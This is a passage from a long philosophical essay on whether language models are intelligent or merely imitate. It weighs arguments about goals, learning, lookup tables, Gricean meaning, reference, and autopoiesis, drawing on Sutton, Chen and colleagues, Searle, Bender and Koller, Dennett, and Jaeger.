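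On 3 December, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Sutton gave a different reason for denying that language models are really intelligent. He called them "learned machines" rather than "learning machines", because they stop learning once their developers finish building them, as 黄 (2026) reported in *图灵奖得主萨顿清华开炮*. This objection is separate from the one about goals, since a machine could stop learning and still pursue a goal. It also faces a counterexample. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, compared language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have trouble remembering recent conversations, and said that such deficits do not show a lack of general intelligence. Sutton could answer that these patients spent decades learning from experience before they fell ill. That would make learning part of how intelligence develops, a weaker requirement than constant learning.

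Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder, also acknowledged on the Sequoia Capital podcast that some deployed models keep learning. Cursor updates the model behind its code-completion tool using data from its users. Javed considers this inefficient because the company pools data from many people, and a single user cannot teach the model something specific.

### The oracle that waits for questions

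Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), the San Diego group, accept much of Sutton's description in their *Nature* Comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* In a passage quoted in the discussion on Daily Nous, they write that current models "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted", and that even coding agents typically act only when a user triggers a task. They deny that this counts against the models, because "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers but only when asked. The historical oracle was a priestess who presumably had goals, so the comparison works only if the oracle is understood as such a system.

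The oracle case is good evidence that something can be intelligent without choosing its own questions. It does not show that intelligence needs no goals, because everyone who consults the oracle gives it the goal of answering their question. Sutton could accept such an oracle if something corrected it when it was wrong.

Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thinks the reply is too quick. He finds it plausible that general intelligence requires the ability to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively. He reports that Chen and colleagues also warn against conflating intelligence with autonomy just because humans have both, and say that autonomy matters for moral responsibility. Conner is right that neither point answers him. The first assumes that intelligence and autonomy can be separated, which he disputes, and the second is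 about moral responsibility rather than intelligence.

An example makes his proposal easier to judge. Suppose an oracle at a railway station answers every question about trains correctly while the hall fills with smoke. A human clerk would raise the alarm. The oracle does nothing until somebody asks about the smoke, and then explains where the fire is and how to get out. It lacks something that a good clerk has, but it understands the danger and knows what to do. If a clerk with the same knowledge stayed silent, people would be more likely to call the clerk callous than stupid, which favours Chen and colleagues. But if somebody asked the oracle what most needed attention and it recommended repainting the benches, it would be bad at judging which goals are worth having, and that does look like a failure of intelligence. We can test for that failure by asking the oracle, without waiting for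 it to act on its own.

The Comment's opening definition, which describes a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, causes a further difficulty. Daniel Story objected on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues take humans as the standard in this definition but later dismiss a demand for bodily skills as biased toward humans. A similar objection applies to goals, because deciding what is worth investigating is a cognitive task that scientists do all the time. "Almost all" allows exceptions, but this would be an important one. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the Comment, has a related complaint, that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the terms were interchangeable.

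In a longer reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that the original definitions of artificial general intelligence included "autonomous goal-directed behavior", and that language models "lack persistent goals". They rely partly on Legg and Hutter's definition, which mentions goals but takes the rewards from outside the agent, so it doesn't support the word "autonomous". Their point about persistence is stronger, because a system that loses track of what it is doing cannot complete a long project, no matter who assigned it. But that is a question of ability, and AI agents already complete some long software tasks.

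Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that very different processes can produce the same output. They cite a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. If intelligence depends partly on how a system reaches its answers, correct answers are incomplete evidence of it, whether or not the system has goals.

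### Whether Block's machine lacks goals or processing

An oracle that answers every question correctly could be indistinguishable from the outside from Ned Block's machine of 1981, which finds every reply in a stored table. Yet Chen and colleagues expect their readers to call the oracle intelligent, while Block expected readers to call his machine unintelligent. The judgments must differ because readers imagine that the oracle works out its answers and know that Block's machine looks them up.

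The table has no goals either, but that does not seem to explain the verdict, which stays the same when we add a goal and change nothing else. Suppose the table controls a robot, with a stored movement for every possible sequence of camera images, and the robot gets to the kitchen around any obstacle put in its way. Its behaviour is now goal-directed. Suppose the builders then add a second table for reaching the garden, and a setting inside the robot that encodes its destination and selects the table. The robot now has a represented goal, if a crude one. It still seems no more intelligent, because the builders worked out every clever move in advance.

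One could object that a setting that selects a table is not a real goal, because having a goal involves working out how to reach it. That may be right, but then the working out is what distinguishes intelligence from imitation, and requiring goals amounts to requiring processing.

The reverse test, adding processing without goals, is harder to carry out. A program that solves an equation by rearranging it until *x* is alone works out its answer, and it seems at least slightly more intelligent than a table of solutions. But getting *x* alone is an outcome that guides its steps, so the program arguably has a represented goal too. Block's machine therefore gives no reason to think that intelligence needs goals, but it does not prove that complicated reasoning is possible without them. The equation program does not need a goal of its own, because the person who typed in the equation supplied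 one.

In the discussion on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin used the stored table to argue against the Comment. He argues that only the people who programmed such a table would be intelligent, so good answers alone cannot establish intelligence. What we know about a system's origin and workings also matters. For example, a shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but should be less sure after learning that many people have been making convincing fakes.

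That is sound advice, but it is a reason to look more closely at the apple and doesn't show that the apple is fake. Maudlin goes further and says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the visible universe, as a full lookup table would have to be. This assumes language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. People call the table unintelligent because they know it only looks things up, and a language model is far too small to work that way.

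Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that people attribute intelligence to one another because they have no other explanation of what humans can do. Vannacci thinks the statistical optimisation of token prediction is enough to explain what language models can do, without any appeal to intelligence. But optimisation describes how developers shape the network, not how the trained network answers a question. The same kind of training might produce one network that has memorised a set of sums and another that adds. Leon Bergen, one of the Comment's authors, told Johnson that "we lack a detailed account of how their abilities emerged". Vannacci accepts that the steps behind an output are hard to retrace, but those steps determine whether a network is calculating or looking up a stored answer.

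### What a calculator does

A pocket calculator is a good test of the inference from "not intelligent" to "imitation". Chen and colleagues mention it as something that lacks general intelligence despite its superhuman ability to calculate. It also has no goals, apart from any one might read into someone pressing its keys. If everything without goals or intelligence merely imitated, a calculator would only imitate arithmetic, but it does in fact calculate.

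A calculator given 8,317 times 6,294 shows 52,347,198. Quite possibly nobody had multiplied those numbers before, so there would have been no earlier answer to copy. The result is correct because of arithmetic, and would be even if every person who tried the multiplication got it wrong.

A stored table could show the same result. It would need an entry for each of the 100 million (10,000 × 10,000) pairs of numbers from 0000 to 9999, and somebody would have to work out every product beforehand. The method taught in schools needs only the 100 products of single digits and rules for carrying and adding. It combines sixteen of those products to multiply two four-digit numbers. If someone had entered the wrong product for 8,317 × 6,294, the table would repeat the error, but a calculator that followed the school method would not. Neither device has goals and neither is intelligent on most accounts,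 but the calculator works out new answers instead of reproducing earlier ones. A system can therefore lack intelligence without merely imitating.

One could reply that a calculator does no arithmetic, because the marks on its display mean nothing to it, and that the person using it does the arithmetic. Even if that is right, the result is real arithmetic, and a tax bill that an accountant works out on a calculator is a real tax bill, not an imitation of one.

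Another reply is that people invented the method and engineers built it in, so the calculator is copying them. In that sense, a pupil who learned long multiplication from a teacher is copying too. Patel gave a better example, from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic and preparing the meat safely takes so many steps that nobody could reason them all out, so young hunters have to imitate their elders, yet they still bring home food. Sutton agreed with Henrich's account but considers such learning a small addition to trial and error. He pointed out that nobody shows a baby how to move its eyes. When he says that language models mimic people, "mimic" covers both learning from what others did and producing something that only looks like what they did, but his evidence is mostly about the learning.

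Arithmetic is an easy case because it has a fixed standard of correctness. A letter of condolence has no such standard, and part of its value may be that somebody meant it. If so, a letter written by a machine without intentions lacks that value, however intelligent the machine is.

A language model could answer 8,317 × 6,294 in at least three ways. It could repeat an answer it saw in its training text, carry out a procedure that amounts to multiplication, or produce eight digits that merely look right. Those digits might begin with 5, because 8,000 times 6,000 is 48 million and both numbers are somewhat larger, and end with 8, because 7 times 4 is 28. Only the third way is an imitation of calculation in the strict sense, while the first is a copy of somebody's answer. The model could have the same goal, or no goal, in all three cases, so we could not tell which method it used by finding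 out whether it has a goal.

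## Whether words mean anything without a speaker's intention

A calculator's answer is right or wrong regardless of what anyone intends by it, but sentences may be different. On one influential view, words mean something only because somebody means something by them. If that is right, and a chatbot intends nothing, its sentences only look like language. This argument for calling AI output imitation does not depend on Sutton's claims about reward and knowledge.

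### Grice's account

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) distinguishes two senses of the verb "mean". If spots on the skin mean measles, the patient must have measles. Three rings on a bus bell can mean that the bus is full even when the conductor is wrong about that. The spots are a symptom, whereas the conductor uses the bell to tell people something. Grice asks what this second kind of meaning consists of.

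Intending to make somebody believe something is not enough to mean it. A person might leave another man's handkerchief at a murder scene so that the detective suspects him, but the handkerchief does not mean that its owner is the murderer. Making the intention obvious is not enough either. When Herod shows Salome the head of John the Baptist, she can see that he wants her to know that John is dead, but the head would have convinced her whatever he intended.

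Grice finds the missing condition by comparing a photograph with a drawing. Suppose a man wants Mr X to know that Mr Y has been too familiar with Mrs X. A photograph of the two would make Mr X suspicious even if he came across it by accident. A drawing would do so only if Mr X realised that the man intended to inform him of something and was not just doodling. According to Grice, the man means something by the drawing but not by the photograph. To mean something is, roughly, to intend to produce an effect in an audience by getting the audience to recognise that intention. The effect can also be an action, as when a policeman waves to make a car stop, though he would not mean anything in this sense if he stopped it by standing in its way.

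This account covers what a speaker means on one occasion. Grice suggests that the standing meaning of an expression, which he calls "timeless", depends on what people in general intend to achieve with it. A signal can therefore have meaning without a speaker. A traffic light's change to red means that traffic must stop, although it would be odd to say that the town council meant this by that particular change. In this case, Grice says only that there "seems to be some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". A chatbot's sentence might similarly have meaning because English speakers have given its words meanings, even if nobody intended that sentence.

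### What the sceptics deny

The literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels take a stricter view and deny that marks made by accident are language at all. In their 1982 essay "Against Theory", someone walking on a beach finds a stanza by Wordsworth in the sand, and then a wave washes up and leaves the second stanza. As *Against Theory, now with bots!* recounts the argument, the walker can only conclude that some agent wrote the poem, such as a living sea or Wordsworth's ghost, or that natural processes made the marks by accident. If it was an accident, the marks "merely seem to resemble words". This is a much stronger claim than that the sea doesn't understand poetry.

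Stanley Fish, another critic, makes the same point with a rock that seems to have the word "help" carved into it. Someone who learns that erosion made the marks will stop trying to interpret them. That is reasonable, because nobody is asking for help, but the marks may still be the word "help". Toril Moi objects that we immediately recognise the words in the sand as words and cannot decide to see them as something else. Grice's distinction allows both sides to be partly right, because the sand may contain a sentence with a standing meaning even though nobody meant anything by it.

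Knapp and Michaels leave open whether computers can speak. They write that "the only real issue is whether computers are capable of intentions", which they treat as a factual question. *Against Theory, now with bots!* says the answer still seems to be no. It opposes the legal scholars Ronald Collins and David Skover, who want American free-speech law to protect computer output because recipients find it meaningful. One could reject their proposal and still think the output means something, since output can have meaning without deserving legal protection.

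*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) is about understanding rather than meaning. Searle was responding to programs from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one kind of story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A reader can tell, without being told, that he did not eat it, and Schank's programs could draw such conclusions too.

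Searle imagines doing by hand the work of a program that answers questions about stories. He sits in a locked room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for matching one set of symbols with another. The rules are so good that his replies are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand the stories either. Its symbols have meaning only for the people who program and use it. Philosophers call this kind of meaning derived intentionality, in contrast to the original intentionality that a person's own thoughts are supposed to have.

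One reply is that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outside the room. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply dispute Searle's assumption that nothing inside a person can understand what the person does not.

Even if Searle is right, his conclusion is narrower than people often suppose. He thinks machines can think, because brains are machines, and denies only that running a program is ever enough for understanding. He also grants that his desk adding machine "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality", so he accepts that a machine can really do some things, rather than just simulate them, without understanding.

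Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* ("NLU" is natural language understanding), ask whether a system could learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which concern something outside language. In symbols,

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains the pairs (*e*, *i*) in which people can use the expression *e* to convey the intent *i*. "Open the window!" pairs with the intent of getting someone to open a window. To understand an expression is to work back from *e* to *i*. Text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller argue that a system that learns from nothing else cannot learn which intents go with them.

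Bender and Koller imagine two people, A and B, who live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates B. It handles small talk well. When A describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus can pass as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that. But when a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon with only some sticks, the octopus cannot help. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and it continued with "You're not going to get away with this!"

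Bender and Koller describe the octopus as "hyper-intelligent". It also has goals and intentions, since it gets lonely and sets out to deceive A. It fails because it has never come across a coconut or a stick. In this example, then, the octopus is intelligent but doesn't understand the language. Bender and Koller say their argument does not depend on whether passing a conversation test would make a system intelligent.

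A current chatbot can give sensible advice about bears and sticks, but it is not quite the system Bender and Koller had in mind. It has been trained on far more text about bears than two islanders would telegraph, and its training usually includes more than text. Another of their examples shows why the training matters. They treat the meaning of a Java program as the way it turns inputs into outputs, and imagine a model that learns from Java code without ever seeing what the code does. Reinforcement learning that runs a model's programs and scores the results supplies some of the information the imagined model lacks.

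The best-known label for this scepticism, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and *AI and the Human* describes the full term as a name for models such as GPT-3 that parrot language. Fenoglio (2026) writes in *Asymmetric Communication* that the paper's concern was the risks of treating fluent text as evidence of understanding or authority. Of these arguments, the parrot comparison comes closest to a charge of mere imitation, since a parrot repeats what it has heard.

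In 1950, Alan Turing remarked that an oral examination can reveal whether someone really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion" (quoted in Rapaport 2026, *Has AI Succeeded?*). The examiner finds out by asking questions that the student could not have prepared for, and does not need to know the student's intentions.

The writer Ted Chiang applied the argument to art in a 2024 *New Yorker* essay, *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*. Chiang describes art as the result of many choices. A person makes about 10,000 choices in writing a 10,000-word story but about 100 in typing a 100-word prompt, and the program has to fill in the rest. He accepts that a person who repeatedly reworked a program's images could make enough choices to produce art with it.

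Chiang also thinks that using language requires an intention to communicate. A dog can communicate that it is happy to see you, but a chatbot that produces the words "I'm happy to see you" is not using language, because it feels and wants nothing. Chiang cites the lack of intention to argue that AI doesn't make art or use language, but his argument that it isn't intelligent relies on Chollet's definition of intelligence, which concerns how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

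### Words with a history

Suppose ants happen to leave tracks in the sand that look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student texts the same sentence to a friend. The student has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this, but the ants have not said anything. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether a language model's sentences are more like the tracks or the text message.

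Luke can refer to Peano without knowing anything substantial about him. Suppose all his information comes from a single mistaken sentence, so that his one substantial belief about Peano is really true of Gödel. When Luke says "Peano", he still refers to Peano, because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. Similarly, the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm". Both examples illustrate externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head.

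If externalism is right, a language model's word "apple" can refer to apples even though the model has no experience with them. The model learned from text written by people whose use of the word goes back to real apples, whereas the ants' tracks have no such history. This is compatible with part of Bender and Koller's argument. They ask whether a model can learn how words relate to things, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether its words stand in that relation, which could be true even if the model didn't know it.

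Mandelkern and Linzen set aside whether the model itself, as distinct from its words, refers to anything, and they leave open whether a word refers only if its user intends to follow a community's usage. If such an intention is required, it cannot be very demanding, because young children refer to things without thinking about reference. In another example, a man called Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. If he learns to write sensible messages, most people would accept that his words refer to things outside. This is good evidence that isolation does not prevent reference, but Izzy presumably has intentions, since one of his messages is a request to get out.

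An automatic announcement at a railway station is a better test of whether each sentence needs its own intention to mean something. The system combines recorded words to announce that the 14:05 to Lisbon is running nine minutes late. Perhaps nobody intended that particular sentence, but passengers understand it, and it is false if the train is on time. A defender of Grice can answer that the railway company's intention to inform passengers lies behind the announcement. That answer would also cover a chatbot, since its developers intend people to take its sentences as answers.

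Other theories rely less on intentions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* describes one based on the function of expressions and another that emphasises the social rules of communication. Either could account for the meaning of the station announcement, which has a clear function and follows the rules of English. The marks left by the waves differ from the announcement and the chatbot's output because people's use of words had no part in producing those marks.

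### Whether only people can mean things

Daniel Dennett, whose "intentional stance" means attributing beliefs and goals to a system in order to predict its behavior, rejects the contrast between original and derived intentionality. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) begins with an American drinks machine that enters a certain internal state when it accepts a quarter. Some Panamanian coins have the same effect. In the United States, a machine that accepts one of these coins has made a mistake. But if a drinks company in Panama chooses the machine because it accepts them, the same state is correct there. The machine is unchanged, and what its state means depends on what people use it for.

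Dennett imagines somebody who wants to sleep in a capsule until the year 2401 and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The sleeper cannot control the robot, so it has to find energy, avoid danger, form alliances and make its own plans, some of which may take a century. Dennett argues that if all the robot's thoughts have only derived intentionality because somebody built it for a purpose, then the same is true of human thoughts. He borrows Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines for their genes, which would make people the products of a design process too.

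One objection is that evolution has no purposes to pass on. Dennett agrees that genes cannot represent or work out anything, but he replies that natural selection can still favour a feature for one reason rather than another, as it favoured hearts because they pump blood and not because of the sound they make. Whether that is enough for meaning is controversial. But anyone who thinks it isn't enough has to explain where else human intentionality comes from, and that explanation might apply to some machines too.

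Fred Dretske thought original intentionality came from learning. He told Dennett that a machine could acquire it, but could not have it at the moment of its creation. Jerry Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the time when it can be mistaken. Most language models have something like that line, because their developers stop training them at some point. It is harder to say what a base model's states would be about on Dretske's account, because the model has learned only to match text and its states might be only about text. Some philosophers would make the separate claim that a system must be alive to have purposes of its own.

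In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and argue that the most capable chatbots do have intentions, along with beliefs, desires and understanding. They start from ordinary descriptions of what chatbots do, such as answering a question or making a suggestion, rather than from how the networks operate. They argue that answering a question implies knowing something, knowing implies believing, and acting implies intending.

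The difficulty with Cappelen and Dever's argument is that it starts by describing chatbots as answering questions. Searle notes that people say an automatic door "knows" when to open, and nobody infers that the door has beliefs. If chatbots "answer" only in that loose sense, their conclusion does not follow. If Cappelen and Dever mean the word strictly, a sceptic will deny that chatbots answer anything. Still, a chatbot's replies fit an enormous range of questions, while a door responds to one thing. By Dennett's standard of rich and reliable prediction, that is a good reason to treat the two differently.

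Fenoglio thinks no evidence about behaviour could settle the matter. In this view, which draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, asserting something means taking on a commitment that other people can challenge and hold you to. If a chatbot wrongly tells a visitor that the museum is open on Mondays, only people can correct the mistake or take responsibility for it. A more capable chatbot would be in the same position, because it still wouldn't belong to the group of people who hold one another to account. Readers still give its sentences a meaning.

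That is a plausible reason to deny that chatbots are speakers in the full sense, but a weaker reason to doubt their intelligence. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems the missing standing. If they could, a change in institutions might make a chatbot a speaker without changing its ability to do mathematics.

Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, argues instead that the first generation of large language models does calculate meaning, but that this calculation has a fundamentally different place in our world, even when it looks like human meaning on the surface. Someone could accept this difference and still think the models are intelligent.

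### A proof in the sand

Suppose chatbots don't intend to communicate anything. To see what this implies about intelligence, imagine that instead of a poem, the waves leave a proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before. The walker copies the proof into Lean, a proof-checking program, which accepts every step. Knapp and Michaels would have to say that the marks in the sand only resembled a proof. But the walker's copy is a proof, and the theorem is as certain as any other that Lean has checked.

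The proof works like Grice's photograph. It convinces people who follow the steps, whether or not anybody wanted to convince them. A promise works more like the drawing. If the waves spell out "I will repay you on Friday", nobody owes any money. Apologies and letters of condolence also depend on somebody meaning them. A chatbot without intentions could therefore produce a real proof but only an imitation apology.

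The waves are not intelligent, so a valid proof does not guarantee an intelligent source. The reason to deny them intelligence is that they produced the proof by luck, not that they had no audience. A 500-character proof in a 30-symbol alphabet is one of more than 10^738 possible strings, so nobody who accepted that the waves produced it by chance would expect them to do it again.

Now suppose that walkers write conjectures in the sand, and every tide leaves a correct proof or a counterexample underneath. Chance would no longer be a credible explanation, so something would have to be working out the answers or retrieving them from a store. If it was working them out, it would be strange to call it unintelligent merely because it did not mean to tell the walkers anything. Knapp and Michaels could reply that the walkers would now believe in an agent with intentions. They might, but their evidence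 would be that the answers kept fitting the questions, and that evidence would be just as good if the source turned out to be a program with no notion of an audience.

People also think without communicating. Someone who solves a chess problem in their head and never mentions it has used intelligence without meaning anything in Grice's sense. So intelligence does not require an intention to communicate. But this person does intend to solve the problem, so the example does not show whether intelligence requires a goal or intention of that kind.

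## The argument that only living things have goals of their own

Some biologists and philosophers think that only living things have goals of their own, so no present-day machine can want anything in the way that a person silently solving a chess problem wants the answer. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, uses this idea to argue that AI of the present kind is extremely unlikely to become more than mimicry. He bases this argument on what a single cell does to stay alive.

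### How a cell makes itself

A living cell continually makes the parts that keep it going. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed this idea in the 1970s under the name autopoiesis, and Jaeger explains it with a model by the biochemist Jannie Hofmeyr. The cell does three jobs:

- It builds proteins, fats and nucleic acids such as DNA out of nutrients. Enzymes, which are proteins themselves, drive the reactions.
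- It provides the conditions in which new proteins fold. A protein starts as a long chain, and it takes on its working shape only if the fluid inside the cell has the right chemical make-up.
- It keeps that fluid right by moving nutrients and salts in, and waste out, through its membrane.

The membrane consists of fats and folded proteins, so the third job depends on the first two. If the cell stopped removing waste, new proteins would fold badly, working enzymes would run short, and the cell could no longer repair its membrane. Biologists call this mutual dependence organisational closure. It means that none of the jobs can begin until the others are under way, which Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) describe as a "starting problem" in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. A new cell avoids this problem by inheriting working parts from its parent cell.

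A cell still needs food from outside, just as a candle flame needs wax. The flame sustains itself for a while by melting the wax it burns, but it doesn't make its own wick, whereas a cell makes the structures that direct its chemistry.

The cell depends on this loop, so sugar is good for it because it keeps the loop running, and poison is bad for it because it breaks the loop. No engineer or owner had to decide that. Jaeger concludes that the cell's primary goal is to go on existing, and that "nobody told it to do so". A thermostat has no such stake in what it does, since a cold room is a failure for the householder but does the thermostat no harm.

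The cell does not need to represent this goal. Jaeger thinks every organism needs some way to anticipate the results of its actions, but he counts simple evolved mechanisms as anticipation, such as the one that steers a bacterium toward food. He calls the ability to set and pursue goals natural agency, and writes that it "does not require any cognition or intention". His argument therefore doesn't support the claim that AI lacks intelligence because it has no intentions, since a cell has none either.

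### From the cell to general intelligence

Jaeger takes his account of general intelligence from a 2020 book by Herbert Roitblat. It includes at least:

- reasoning
- solving problems
- learning
- using common sense
- setting and adjusting one's own goals
- dealing with ambiguous and ill-defined situations
- creating new ways to represent what one knows

He thinks formal rules can capture only the first three, and learning only in part. He argues that general intelligence includes setting one's own goals, that only a system that makes itself can do this, and that algorithms do not make themselves. He supports this argument with three contrasts between organisms and algorithms.

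The first is self-making. People give an algorithm its instructions, data and objective, even when the objective is as broad as predicting text. It also does no work to stay in existence. Somebody can store it, erase it and reload it, and it will run as before.

His second contrast concerns embodiment. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. A cell has no such separation, because its DNA specifies the enzymes that read the DNA, and those enzymes work only after a folding process that the DNA does not encode. It is as if a program built the chip it runs on. Jaeger argues that putting software into a robot doesn't remove the difference, because engineers still have to supply the sensors and motors.

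The last contrast is between a "small world" and a "large world", terms from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a small world, such as chess, every problem has a definite starting point and target and a finite set of steps to search through. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, so an organism has to work out what its problem is before it can solve it. Jaeger holds that an algorithm always operates in a small world made of its code and data.

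One could object that somebody might program a self-making system. Jaeger agrees that simulations can reproduce some of the dynamics, and mentions John von Neumann's self-reproducing patterns on a grid. But he argues, citing mathematical work by the biologist Robert Rosen, that any such simulation must leave out part of what an organism can do. Even if he is right, the missing part may not matter for intelligence. A weather model leaves out most of the atmosphere's detail, and its forecasts can still be correct.

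Jaeger concludes that artificial general intelligence, if it ever comes, will come from a biological laboratory, and that the field should call its work "algorithmic mimicry". He means mainly that algorithms mimic an agent, not that everything they produce is a copy. He writes that algorithms really do "count", "calculate" and "compute", and he lists long mathematical proofs among the tasks at which they outperform people. A program could therefore find an original proof without imitating anyone else's and still count as algorithmic mimicry in his sense. He is harsher about language models, siding with those who call them "stochastic parrots".

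### Conversation without agency

In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros start from a similar view of life but reach a different conclusion about intelligence. They use three conditions for agency that Barandiaran proposed in 2009 with Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde.

- **Individuality:** the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings.
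- **Normativity:** what the system needs in order to continue determines what counts as success or failure for it.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of what it does. A nurse may do exactly what a patient needs, but the patient is not the one acting.

A language model fails the first condition, according to Barandiaran and Almendros, because people build and maintain it and its own activity does not affect it. It is even hard to say whether the individual would be the text being processed, the network or the computer running it. It fails the second because its measure of error comes from outside and nothing it does puts its existence at risk. They are less strict about the third. A model responds to prompts, but it also reads its own earlier output as it writes, and memory, tools and planning let it initiate more of what happens next.

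Their conclusion about individuality fits a model in use better than one in training, because in reinforcement learning the scores a model's answers receive change the network. But people chose the procedure that produces those scores, so the second condition remains the harder one to meet.

Their account also allows for goals that have little to do with metabolism. A person's habits support one another and add up to an identity with its own standards. Barandiaran and Almendros use themselves as an example, struggling to get a sentence right because they want to make a good contribution as philosophers. If habits can ground goals, it is less obvious that a system has to be alive to have goals of its own. They leave open whether some future digital system could be a real agent.

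Barandiaran and Almendros deny that present models are agents, but they take the models' abilities seriously. They call a chatbot an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks". It learned from text that people wrote for a purpose, so its replies have the structure of purposeful speech, and later training keeps them within bounds that people find acceptable. A user can therefore have a real conversational experience with it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi had described such systems as agency without intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros instead suggest "(collective) intelligence without agency", since the intelligence comes from the many people who wrote the text. They accept most of what Jaeger says about organisms, so their disagreement with him shows that the biology does not settle whether an intelligent system needs goals of its own.

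### Relevance and the charge of circularity

Jaeger's argument depends heavily on his list of abilities. If general intelligence by definition includes setting one's own goals, then anything without such goals lacks it, and autopoiesis only explains why some things have no such goals. Someone who prefers Legg and Hutter's definition, in which the rewards come from outside the agent, could accept every fact about cells and still reject Jaeger's conclusion.

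Jaeger and colleagues offer a reason that does not depend on the list. In a large world there are endless facts to consider, so acting sensibly requires picking out the few that matter. They argue that facts matter only in light of a goal, and that a system that wants nothing cannot tell what is relevant to it. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point about learning. Any two things resemble each other in countless ways, and an organism's needs determine which resemblances it should generalise from. If this is right, common sense and the handling of ill-defined problems depend on a system having goals of its own.

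In one of their examples, a paramecium, a single-celled creature, is so small that water is like syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. A porpoise hardly notices the syrupiness and needs a streamlined body instead. The relevant properties of water therefore depend on the creature and what it is doing.

But suppose a doctor sends a robot the size of a paramecium through a patient's eye to deliver a drug. The robot has to deal with the same syrup, although the goal is the doctor's. In the same way, a request for the cheapest route to Lisbon makes ticket prices relevant and the colour of the seats irrelevant. Jaeger and colleagues could rightly answer that the prices matter to the traveller and not to the chatbot, but to give a good answer the chatbot only has to pick out the facts that matter to the traveller.

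Jaeger also describes a regress. To search for a solution, a system must know which aspects of the problem are relevant, and finding those requires another search. Organisms could not reason their way out of this regress either, but they inherit mechanisms that many generations of trial and error have shaped to respond to the right things. Training might give a network useful responses in a similar way.

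*Sense-Making Reconsidered*, which belongs to the tradition that ties mind to life, accepts that language models have "effectively overcome the commonsense knowledge problem in practice". It argues that the tradition must therefore accept either that language models make sense of the world in their own way without being alive, or that their skill with language never required making sense of it. The paper prefers the first answer. The second would also be a problem for Jaeger, because a system with nothing at stake could then do the work that he reserves for organisms.

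### Whether natural selection assigns organisms their goals

If every goal that comes from a design process counts as assigned, then perhaps organisms have only assigned goals too. Dennett uses a computerised encyclopedia to illustrate the view he opposes. Its only goal is the "artificial and derived" one of answering users' questions. He thinks people's purposes derive from their genes in much the same way, and in *Postscript, 1994* he adds that the underlying biology is not even controversial.

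Honeybees provide some support for Dennett. A worker bee usually dies after stinging a mammal, which is easier to explain if her behaviour serves the genes she shares with the hive than if her primary goal is to stay alive. Jaeger acknowledges such exceptions in a footnote and explains most of them by the benefit to offspring and other relatives. But when an organism helps to spread its genes by acting against its own survival, it is harder to maintain that all its other goals derive from the goal of survival.

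Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, replies that Dennett misunderstands natural selection. Nanay draws on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who holds that selection only eliminates. Suppose an animal has two offspring. One has a useful new trait and survives, while the other lacks it and dies. The survivor then has a daughter with the same trait. Sober says mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has the trait, and the death of the survivor's sibling makes no difference to that. Karen Neander disagrees, at least where changes accumulate over many generations. Nanay therefore concludes that Dennett's comparison between selection and a programmer relies on a disputed claim.

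If Sober is right that natural selection does not alter any organism, then AI training differs from selection in a way that supports the biologists' argument. A training program alters the network that made an error and moves it toward an objective that people chose. But this difference would not show that organisms choose their goals, since a cell did not choose its DNA or choose to maintain itself.

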